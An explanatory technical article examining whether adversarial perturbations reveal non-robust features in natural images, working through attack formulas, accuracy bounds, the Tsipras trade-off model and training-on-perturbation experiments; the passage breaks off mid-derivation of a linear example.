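# Whether adversarial perturbations reveal non-robust features in natural inputs

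## The claim and the terms it depends on

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cat" or "dog", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter the classifier's output. It can turn a correct label into a wrong one even when a person can't see the change. Researchers have proposed many defences, which are changes to a classifier's training, the model itself or the processing of its inputs, meant to keep predictions correct under attack.

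Attacks are meant to lower accuracy, but in some evaluations a defended classifier scores higher on attacked inputs than on untouched ones. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) tested a defence for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text descriptions. Averaged over 13 image datasets, CLIP correctly classified 62.57% of unmodified images without the defence and 80.94% of attacked images with it.

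One reading of such a result runs as follows:

1. Accuracy on attacked inputs came out above the clean baseline.
2. Undoing the attack completely would only have brought accuracy back to that baseline, so the defence must have removed something else that was causing errors.
3. The attack did not put that something there, so the natural inputs contained it from the start.
4. The defence therefore strips it from benign inputs as well, and improves the classifier even when nobody attacks.

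The usual candidates for the "something" are noise and non-robust features. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label in natural data, but whose link to the label a small perturbation can reverse. If the inference is sound, a defence also improves accuracy on ordinary inputs, and we can learn about ordinary photographs from attack scores. Whether it is sound depends on what an attack does to an input, what a defence removes, and which accuracy figure is the clean baseline.

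### Attacks and defences

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition. For a natural input x, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within a distance ε of x and the model misclassifies it. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no colour value in any pixel may change by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each one to change by up to 4. The ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so one pixel can change a lot if the others change little.

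Most attacks use the model's gradient. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the model becomes less inclined to give the true label y. The gradient of L with respect to x gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

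Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step the operator Π moves the result back inside the budget around x:

$$x^{t} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t-1}, y)\right)\right)$$

Su and Balogh ran PGD for ten steps of 1/255 each, with a budget of 4/255 and a random starting point. Undefended CLIP's accuracy fell from 62.57% to 0.11%.

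Both formulas contain the true label y and increase the loss. Reversing the sign decreases the loss instead, which can correct the model's prediction on an image it misclassifies. A perturbation that does this is called a hypocritical perturbation. A small perturbation can therefore correct or break a prediction, depending on how it was computed and which model receives it. Perturbations computed on one model often affect another, which is known as transfer.

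Defences intervene at different points. Adversarial training changes the model and leaves the inputs alone. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on natural inputs, whereas adversarial training minimises the average loss under the worst perturbation in an allowed set Δ(x), with θ standing for the model's weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L_{\theta}(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

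In practice an attack such as PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner maximum at each training step.

Input-processing defences alter the image before the classifier receives it. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) combines a spectral filter, which acts on the input's spatial frequencies, with a step that reconstructs the input. Diffusion purification uses a generative model. *NADD* (2026) describes a forward process that adds random noise to dilute the adversarial perturbation, and a reverse process that then denoises the result. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, purification moved attacked images farther from the clean originals rather than back towards them.

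Su and Balogh's defence is even further from cleaning, since it never edits the image it classifies. It makes five copies by flipping and rotating the image, then compares CLIP's internal representation of each copy with that of the original. If the differences point in roughly the same direction, the defence treats the image as attacked and shifts the original's representation along that direction. This correction could raise accuracy without removing any harmful pattern from the input, so "the defence removed something harmful" is at best a metaphor.

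A defence is supposed to protect robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unmodified inputs, because leaving the input alone is one of the allowed perturbations. Computing it exactly is usually intractable, as Carlini and colleagues note, so evaluators run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Any one attack may miss a perturbation that causes an error, so the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

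That bound can be very loose. Some defences produce gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail even though harmful perturbations still exist. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider tests with standard attacks to be of very limited use and ask for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence. Su and Balogh built two adaptive attacks against their own method. On six of their datasets, its accuracy was 76.67% under ordinary PGD and 7.21% under the stronger adaptive attack with the same budget. The gap was wider for the defence Sabre. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traced signs of gradient masking to a bug in Sabre's evaluation code, and correcting a single line reduced its robust accuracy to 0%.

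### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) introduced the vocabulary of non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider two classes, labeled y = +1 (say, dogs) and y = −1 (cats). A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label at least to the degree ρ:

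$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

Suppose most dogs in an image collection are on lawns and most cats are indoors. The amount of green in an image is then a useful feature, even though it has nothing to do with the animal, because a feature only has to help predict the label to count as useful.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if a correlation of at least γ remains after an adversary has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for every image:

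$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Ear shape is a plausible example, because changing each pixel value by four steps out of 255 does not make a pointed ear hang down.

A useful non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the robust condition for any γ of zero or more. Under the worst perturbation within the budget, its correlation with the label is negative, so it indicates the wrong class. For example, dog and cat fur might differ in a fine grain by one or two brightness steps. A person would not notice the difference, but a classifier could learn it, and a perturbation within the budget could replace the dog's grain with the cat's.

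A linear feature f(x) is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights wᵢ, plus a constant. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction and lowers y·f(x) by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, which reduces the feature's usefulness from ρ to ρ − ε·Σ|wᵢ|. A feature that gathers a little evidence from each of many thousands of pixels has a large Σ|wᵢ|, so an invisible change to each pixel is enough to make the remaining usefulness negative. Robustness also depends on the budget ε, since the same feature may be robust at 1/255 and non-robust at 8/255.

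Using these definitions, Ilyas and colleagues hypothesise that adversarial vulnerability results from models' sensitivity to features that generalise well. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, and an attacker then manipulates the non-robust ones to make the model fail. The hypothesis also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, because two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features. The evidence comes from training experiments, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduced on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all vulnerability has this source.

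On this account, non-robust features help on ordinary inputs. A defence that suppressed them should therefore lower clean accuracy, which is the opposite of what the inference from attacked scores requires. The account and the inference don't strictly contradict each other, because usefulness is an average. Take a feature whose value is always +1 or −1 and whose ρ is 0.6. It agrees with the label on 80% of images and points the wrong way on the other 20%, and a model that relies on it may misclassify some of that 20% without an attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, argue that this happens on real photographs. They use the term "natural jammer" for a non-robust signal that points away from the true label on an unmodified image. For the inference to hold, non-robust features must exist in natural data and do more harm than good there, at least under the defence in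 question.

### Four accuracies and two clean baselines

Evaluating a defence gives four accuracies, one for each combination of defence or no defence and attack or no attack. The percentages in the table are Su and Balogh's averages over 13 datasets.

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmodified inputs** | A, undefended clean accuracy: 62.57% | B, defended clean accuracy: 60.20% |
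| **Outputs of one particular attack** | C, undefended attacked accuracy: 0.11% | D, defended attacked accuracy: 80.94% |

Both A and B are accuracies on clean inputs, and authors call either one the clean baseline. The meaning of "vanilla" also varies. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses it for models with no defence. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes an add-on for robust models, the "vanilla" model lacks only the add-on and has been adversarially trained. A reader who mistakes its clean accuracy for A will set the baseline too low.

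Even a correctly labelled A has to come from a matching model. In Su and Balogh's comparison, TeCoA, a version of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, reached 35.63% on clean images, about 27 points below the original CLIP. CLIP fine-tuned non-adversarially on the same dataset reached 56.60%, so roughly six of the 27 points come from the fine-tuning rather than the defence.

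The attacked accuracies are also hard to match. If an evaluator computes the perturbations on the undefended model and reuses them on the defended one, D measures how well that attack transfers. If the evaluator computes new perturbations on the defended model, C and D are measured on different images.

In most evaluations, B is lower than A, and D is much lower than B. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, *VanillaBench* reports that robust models have clean accuracies of 82–94% and robust accuracies of 27–64% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. No robust model there beat an undefended model of the same architecture on clean images, and in directly matched pairs the robust model scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower. In Su and Balogh's figures, B is also lower than A, but D is anomalously higher than both.

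Only the comparison of B with A directly tests whether a defence helps on benign inputs, because the inputs stay the same and only the defence changes. The comparison of D with B keeps the defended model fixed and changes the inputs. If D is larger, the attacked versions were easier for that model than the originals, possibly because of the attack itself. Su and Balogh suggest that an attack that pushes an image away from its true class leaves a trace of the direction it pushed in, which their defence can follow back. This explanation does not involve any defect in the natural image.

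A comparison of D with A changes both things at once. The difference is a sum of two parts:

$$D - A = (D - B) + (B - A)$$

For Su and Balogh's averages, the left side is 18.37 points, the sum of +20.74 for the change of inputs and −2.37 for the defence's effect on clean images. A reader given A and D but not B would see the gain but could not tell how much of it came from each part, or that the defence lowers accuracy on clean images.

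A defence can also raise clean accuracy while offering little protection. Test-time transformation ensembling, one of the other methods in the same comparison, combines a model's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of an image. It raised CLIP's average clean accuracy from 62.57% to 62.96%, but accuracy under attack was only 8.63%.

B minus A equals the share of corrected inputs, which go from wrong to right, minus the share of broken inputs, which go from right to wrong. This also holds when the defence replaces the model instead of processing the image. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 image classifier with an adversarially trained one (ℓ2 norm, ε = 1) on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. On unmodified images, the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140 that the standard one got wrong, and wrong on 5,002 that the standard one got right. Accuracy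 fell from 76.15% to 70.4%, so B was below A even though more than 4% of the images were corrected.

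## What theory allows when accuracy rises under attack

The rule that robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy has a short proof for deterministic classifiers, which always give the same input the same label. Let f be such a classifier, and let R be the set of labelled inputs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y under every perturbation δ of size at most ε. Robust accuracy is the probability of R. The zero perturbation is one of the allowed δ, so every member of R also satisfies f(x) = y. R is therefore a subset of the inputs that f gets right when they are clean, and its probability can't be larger:

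$$\Pr\left[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\right] \;\le\; \Pr\left[f(x)=y\right]$$

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) also gives the size of the gap for two-class problems, where robust error equals clean error plus a "boundary error", the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation.

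Accuracy on one attack's outputs is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it can be higher or lower than clean accuracy. Su and Balogh write that their defence's robust accuracy often exceeds its clean accuracy, and that the field generally considers this impossible. But they measured accuracy under PGD, and that can exceed clean accuracy. The robust accuracy of their defended CLIP cannot exceed its clean average of 60.20%.

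### Counting corrected and broken inputs

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 clean test inputs. An attack then makes it mislabel 12 of those 900 and correctly label 30 of the other 100.

| | Right when attacked | Wrong when attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 888 | 12 | 900 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **Total** | 918 | 82 | 1,000 |

Attacked accuracy is 91.8%, which is 1.8 points above clean accuracy. But only 888 of the 1,000 inputs are classified correctly both with and without the perturbation, so robust accuracy is at most 88.8%. The 30 inputs that the perturbation corrects don't count as robust, because an attacker can cause an error on each one by leaving it unperturbed.

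Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each input by the worst result over all the attacks tried on it. If the evaluator counts the unmodified input as one of the attacks, this method gives 88.8%. They also note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input. An evaluator who attacks only the 900 correctly classified inputs and counts the rest as errors will report 88.8% and miss the 30 corrections. The rise appears only when the evaluator also perturbs inputs that the model already got wrong.

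The change in accuracy is the share of images whose predictions the attack changes from wrong to right, minus the share it changes from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by 20.74 points for Su and Balogh's defended model, so PGD must have corrected at least 20.74% of the images on average. That is more than half of the 39.80% that the model got wrong without an attack.

### How an attack can correct an input

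When an attack uses the true label and the gradient of the model under test, each small step raises that model's loss, so an input the model already gets wrong should stay wrong. The attack can correct the error when one of these conditions fails, for example because the steps are too large, and this doesn't require a harmful pattern in the natural image.

The evaluator may have computed the perturbation on another model. Let g be the gradient of the tested model's loss, and let sᵢ be +1 where the two models' gradients have the same sign at pixel i and −1 where the signs differ. One FGSM step on the other model changes the tested model's loss by approximately

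$$\epsilon \sum_i s_i\,|g_i|$$

If the pixels with differing signs account for more than half of the total |gᵢ|, the loss falls, and the perturbation acts as a hypocritical perturbation on the tested model, although nobody designed it as one. Even a small perturbation of this kind may be enough to make the model correctly classify a misclassified input close to the decision boundary.

Other attacks push an input away from the model's predicted label rather than its true label. These labels are the same when the model classifies the input correctly, but when it doesn't, the attack lowers the model's confidence in a wrong answer. With two classes, leaving the wrong class means entering the right one, so a fully successful attack would turn 90% accuracy into 10%, and that 10% would consist entirely of corrected inputs. With more classes, the input may land in another wrong class. *Rectifying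 Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses this effect in a defence that treats every input as adversarial and attacks it again until the predicted label changes. According to the paper, this should restore the true label when the wrong class and the right class share enough of a boundary. Carlini and colleagues report that some papers call any altered input adversarial if its predicted label differs from the original prediction. By that definition, a correction counts as a successful attack, so the attack's success rate can rise along with the model's accuracy.

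A perturbation can also carry the true label, y. FGSM and PGD both use y, so the attacked image depends on the label as well as the original image. An attack could even encode y in the lowest bit of a few pixels, and a classifier that decoded those bits would score 100%. No classifier can be that accurate on clean images if some of them are ambiguous, because a clean image contains no such code. Attacked accuracy can therefore exceed the best clean accuracy that any classifier could reach. Su and Balogh suspect something similar in their own results. If so, their correction should work less well when the attack has less label-dependent information to use, which can be tested. A related effect is label leaking, in which models trained on FGSM examples score higher on such examples than on clean images, and *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) reports a similar phenomenon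 under PGD.

Randomised defences, which add noise or pick a random transformation on each run, can give the same image different labels. Suppose such a defence always gets 850 of 1,000 images right, always gets 50 wrong, and gets each of the remaining 100 right half the time. Its expected accuracy is 90%. If an evaluator runs it twice on unmodified images, about 25 go from wrong to right and about 25 from right to wrong. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

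For a randomised defence, the bound still holds for expected accuracy if the attacker chooses the perturbation before the defence draws its random numbers. If the evaluator fixes those numbers, the classifier is deterministic and the bound holds exactly. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that attacks succeed with the randomness fixed. If it is not fixed, an attack may compute its gradient under one draw and be tested under another, much like an attack transferred from another model.

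Sampling error matters less when the evaluator uses the same images for both scores. In the example with 1,000 inputs, 42 predictions changed, 30 from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time. If the evaluator had instead measured 90.0% on one random set of 1,000 images and 91.8% on another, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least 1.8 points in either direction about one time in six.

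A reporting error can also make accuracy appear to rise under attack. An appendix to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives test accuracies of 70.05% on clean images and 74.65% on attacked ones for an adversarially trained linear classifier of handwritten 5s and 7s. For a two-class linear classifier, the gradient direction is exactly the worst direction for every input, and moving along it can never correct a mistake, so the two figures can't both be right for the same test images. A misprint in the clean figure seems the most likely explanation, since the table gives 94.05% for clean training images.

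### A model in which stripping features costs accuracy

The main argument of that paper bears on the other half of the inference, the idea that a defence improves a classifier by removing non-robust features from benign inputs. Tsipras and colleagues built a small mathematical model with one robust feature and many non-robust ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

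$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

Let p be 0.95, so x₁ matches the label 95% of the time. The other d features are independent Gaussian variables with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Let η = 3/√d. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and the sign of one of these features matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

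Averaging the weak features cancels most of their noise. The average has mean ηy and variance 1/d, so its sign is correct with probability

$$\Pr\left[\mathcal N\!\left(\eta,\tfrac1d\right)>0\right]=\Phi(\eta\sqrt d)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.87\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Adding x₁ with the best possible weight raises this only to about 99.95%. A learner that cares only about clean accuracy will therefore rely almost entirely on the weak features.

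If an adversary can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here, it can shift each weak feature by that amount against the label. This changes each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, and their average is then correct with probability Φ(−3), or about 0.13%. A change of 2η is too small to flip the sign of x₁, which is either +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore scores 95% with or without the attack.

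The four accuracies are A = 99.87%, B = 95%, C = 0.13% and D = 95%. The defence removes exactly the features that the attack exploits, yet D only equals B, and both are 4.87 points below A. Removing every non-robust feature therefore doesn't produce the anomaly in this model.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes the trade-off. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy at a budget of 2η or more is at most

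$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. The proof relies on the shift making the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. Let the classifier's clean error rate be α when x₁ is right and β when x₁ is wrong. An attacked input with a correct x₁ looks like a natural input of the other class with a wrong x₁. The classifier gets the attacked input right whenever it would get that natural input wrong, which happens at rate β. Its clean error is pα + (1 − p)β, and its accuracy under this attack is pβ + (1 − p)α. Since p is at least one half, the accuracy under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

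If non-robust features are useful, as Ilyas and colleagues hypothesise, removing them should lower the clean accuracy of real classifiers. The CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues are consistent with this prediction. Ordinary training reached 92.20% on clean images, and adversarial training reached 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A larger budget makes more features non-robust, so under the model we would expect clean accuracy to fall further as the budget grows. Training on an equal mix of natural and attacked images at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.93% to 37.56%. These figures alone can't show that lost features caused the drop in clean accuracy, because adversarial training also makes the learning problem harder in other ways.

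How much accuracy is lost depends on how much the non-robust features add to the robust ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an extreme example where the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. The best clean classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that always outputs +1 gets 50% on both. At the other extreme, the robust features alone are enough. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a setting in which adversarial training can reach perfect test accuracy at any perturbation budget.

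Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse images made of patches. A few patches contain a strong robust feature of the class, and many contain a weak non-robust one. A network can classify clean images almost perfectly using only the robust features or only the non-robust ones. Ordinary training still favours the non-robust features. Early in training, the weight on a feature grows with a sum over patches, in which the feature's strength in each patch is raised to a power. In their simulation the power is 3, so one robust patch of strength 2 contributes 8, while fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1 contribute 15 in total. Adversarial training eventually shifts the network to the robust feature, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

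So stripping useful non-robust features should lower clean accuracy or leave it about the same. This prediction also assumes that the classifier weights its features sensibly. In Li and Li's analysis, training favours the features whose weights grow fastest, which may not be the most accurate. A network could rely on a fairly good non-robust feature and neglect a better robust one, and removing the first might then raise accuracy. Li and Li don't prove that this happens, since both kinds of feature are nearly perfect in their model.

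### What a gain from stripping would mean

If a defence raises accuracy on clean images by removing something from them, the undefended classifier can't have been the best possible one, because processing an image can't add information about its label. The classifier must have given too much weight to something, most likely useless noise or misleading cues.

When training data is limited, a classifier picks up noise. Tsipras and colleagues compare this to tossing a fair coin N times, where the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √N. Similarly, a pixel unrelated to the label will have a chance correlation with it of about 1/√N over N training images. With 100 images that is 0.1, more than three times the true correlation of 0.03 that each weak feature has when d is 10,000. A standard classifier gives weight to both kinds of correlation. In their experiments, adversarial training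 improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss.

An extension of their model shows how noise can hide the value of useful features. If the classifier averages the d weak features with 3d features of pure noise, all equally weighted, the noise halves the signal-to-noise ratio and accuracy falls from Φ(3), which is 99.87%, to Φ(1.5), which is 93.3%. A defence that strips all 4d features and leaves x₁ raises clean accuracy to 95%, while one that removed only the noise would raise it to 99.87%. The first defence's gain of 1.7 points therefore doesn't show that everything it removed was harmful.

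Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that, under the formal definition, a useful non-robust feature can be the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. One example is f = (x₁ + z)/√2, where z is standard Gaussian noise spread over so many pixels that a small perturbation can change it greatly. This feature is useful because it correlates with the label at 0.64, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing z. Its sign is correct 80.7% of the time, and removing z would raise that to 95%. Ilyas and colleagues argue that their training experiments rule out this construction as an explanation of their results, because classifiers trained on such features would not generalise.

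Cues that mislead a trained classifier, like the natural jammers of Zhang and colleagues, do so only on some images. If a cue pointed to the wrong class on average in the training data, training would reverse the sign of its weight, and the cue would become useful. Removing a misleading cue from every image corrects the images it misleads but causes errors on others, and a well-weighted classifier loses more accuracy than it gains.

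The original hypothesis says that the features that make a classifier vulnerable generalise well. Someone who says that a defence improves clean accuracy by removing non-robust features is claiming instead that those features, or the weights the classifier gives them, generalise badly. Both claims can be true of different features in the same classifier, but evidence for the first isn't evidence for the second.

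### When test data differ from training data

The prediction can reverse if the link between a feature and the label changes after training. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, suppose that training happens as before, nobody attacks the inputs, and x₁ stays 95% reliable, but the weak features have a different mean in the test data.

| Mean of weak features at test time | Accuracy of their average | Accuracy of x₁ alone |
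|---|---|---|
| ηy, as in training | 99.87% | 95% |
| ηy/2 | 93.3% | 95% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| −ηy | 0.13% | 95% |

Removing the weak features helps once they fall below about 55% of their original strength. In the last row, the shift in the data has the same effect as the earlier attack. A camera or compression method that altered fine texture could weaken such features in real photographs.

A clean gain on shifted data would help anyone who uses the classifier on such data, but it would not show that the features were noise in the original photographs, where they may have predicted the label very well. A feature that is robust to small perturbations may still fail under a shift. In the earlier example of dogs on lawns, a budget of 4/255 hardly changes the amount of green, so a defence that strips only non-robust features would leave that feature in place, and the classifier could still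 mistake a dog on a sofa for a cat.

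## Training experiments: can a model learn from perturbations alone?

The theoretical models contain useful non-robust features by design. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain them too. They built altered training sets, trained new networks on them in the ordinary way, and measured accuracy on unmodified test images. Nobody can list a photograph's features and delete some by hand, so the team used trained networks to control which features each altered image contained.

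### A training set of robust features

To build a set that contains mainly robust features, Ilyas and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. They used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The last layer of this network is a linear classifier, and the numbers that enter it are the network's representation of the image, written g(x). Two images with the same representation always get the same prediction. For each training image x, the team searched for a new image x_r whose representation was as close as possible to that of x:

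$$\min_{x_r}\; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The search started at another training image, x₀, chosen without regard to the label of x, and took 1,000 gradient steps. The finished image then received the label of x, and the images made this way form the "robustified" set. Suppose x shows a frog and x₀ shows a truck. The search adds to the truck whatever the robust network uses to recognise this frog. The method assumes that features the robust network doesn't use stay as they were in the truck. If so, they don't help to predict "frog", because x₀ was chosen at random. The search can't guarantee this, because it has no access to those features and can't hold them fixed.

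The control experiment used the same procedure but took g from a normally trained network. These images still look mostly like x₀, so a person would see a truck labeled "frog". The table gives accuracies on the original CIFAR-10 test set, with the last two columns measured under ℓ2 attacks.

| Training set and method | Unmodified test images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
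| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified set, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control set, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained on the control set classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly, although a person would call most of its training labels wrong. A network trained on the robustified set, without adversarial training, classified nearly half of the test images correctly under attack at ε = 0.25. Longer attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps, lowered that figure by at most two percentage points. Both results held for a different architecture from the one that supplied g.

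But the robustness is weaker than this suggests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robustified set and used AutoAttack to attack networks trained on it. At ε = 0.5, accuracy under attack was 18.93%, close to the original figure, but only 8.24% when they trained without flipped and cropped copies of the images. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it was about 12% even with those copies. Some of the vulnerability must therefore come from the model and its training, or from non-robust features that the construction failed to remove.

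The accuracies on unmodified images matter most for interpreting the scores under attack. Training on robust features alone lowered clean accuracy from 95.25% to 85.40%, which agrees with the prediction that losing useful features lowers accuracy. The missing features can't explain the whole drop, because training on the control set, which kept the features of an ordinary network, still lowered accuracy by 7.57 points. Rebuilding 50,000 images by gradient descent evidently lowers accuracy too.

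### Training on attacked images with the attacker's labels

Ilyas and colleagues then turned to adversarial perturbations themselves. For each training image x with label y, they chose a different kind of label, a target t, and computed a perturbation that made an ordinary classifier C predict t:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

The attack is PGD with the sign reversed, so it lowers the loss for the target label t instead of raising the loss for the true label y. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, that budget would change each value by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. The perturbed images look almost the same as the originals. The researchers then replaced each image's true label with t and trained a new network from scratch on the result.

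The experiments used two methods of choosing the target class t. In the random-label set, t is chosen at random, so an image's visible content does not predict its new label. In the fixed-label set, t is the class that follows the image's original class in the list, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every truck is labeled "airplane". Visible content does predict the label in that set, but a network that learns this relationship will classify natural cats as deer and lose accuracy on the original test set.

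The team repeated both experiments on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones such as "dog" and "insect". They measured all accuracies on the unmodified test images with their original labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

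Random guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If each of those classes supplies equally many test images, a network that always predicts "dog" scores 58%. The relabelled training sets don't bias a network towards dogs, but CIFAR-10 is still the clearer test. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs that other researchers collected for the same ten classes, the random-label network scored 55% and the fixed-label network 44%, so the results don't depend on peculiarities of the original test set.

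### Why the test images have to be unmodified

In this design, only the training images are perturbed. The test images are the unmodified photographs normally used to measure clean accuracy. An attack that leaves a trace of the true label in its output can raise accuracy on attacked images, but not on these. If a network that has learned only from perturbations classifies natural photographs correctly, the patterns in the perturbations must also occur in natural photographs and predict their labels.

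Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain what would have happened if the original classifier had given a large weight to some quantity unrelated to the class in natural images, perhaps because it had overfitted. An attacker could fool this classifier by shifting the quantity slightly. A new network trained on the attacked images would learn to rely on the same quantity and would do no better than chance on natural test images.

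In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish drones from non-drones (birds, bald eagles and airliners). Each classifier had a small trainable part on top of a fixed network pre-trained on ImageNet: MobileNetV3-small (3 million parameters), EfficientNetB0 (5.3 million) or ResNet18 (11 million). They then gave every image a random label, drone or non-drone, perturbed it towards that label, and trained new classifiers on the perturbed images and their new labels.

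Unlike the CIFAR-10 team, they tested the new classifiers on perturbed images as well as the originals. They measured average precision, which is perfect when a classifier ranks every drone above every other object. At ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, the MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 classifiers scored nearly perfectly on perturbed test images. But all the classifiers trained on the 0.5 sets performed at about chance on the original test images. An evaluator who tested only on perturbed images would have concluded that MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 had found highly useful patterns.

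Lau and colleagues conclude that one-class classifiers can learn non-robust features that are useless for the task. Their large perturbation budgets limit how far this applies to the usual attacks. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets every colour value change by half its range, which is enough to turn black into mid-grey and can overwrite visible content. They chose large budgets because an ℓ2 attack of 0.25 had no effect on their classifiers and an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 had only a mild effect. Performance on the original images rose as the budget shrank, so the failure on those images may be partly specific to very strong perturbations.

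### How a classifier learns from perturbations

It may seem odd that a network can learn about cats from pictures of trucks with a faint pattern added. A linear example with two classes makes the mechanism visible. Let the labels be +1 and −1, shift the inputs so that they average zero, and set the classifier's weights to the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels:

$$m = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

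The classifier predicts the sign of m·x. These weights point in the same direction as the first gradient step of an ordinary linear classifier that starts from zero. Let u be m divided by its length. Within an ℓ2 budget of ε, the most effective way to push an input towards label t is to add εtu. If we now train a new classifier by the same rule on the perturbed inputs and their target labels tᵢ, its weights are

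$$w' = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i\,(x_i + \epsilon\, t_i u) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i x_i + \epsilon u$$

because tᵢ² is always 1.

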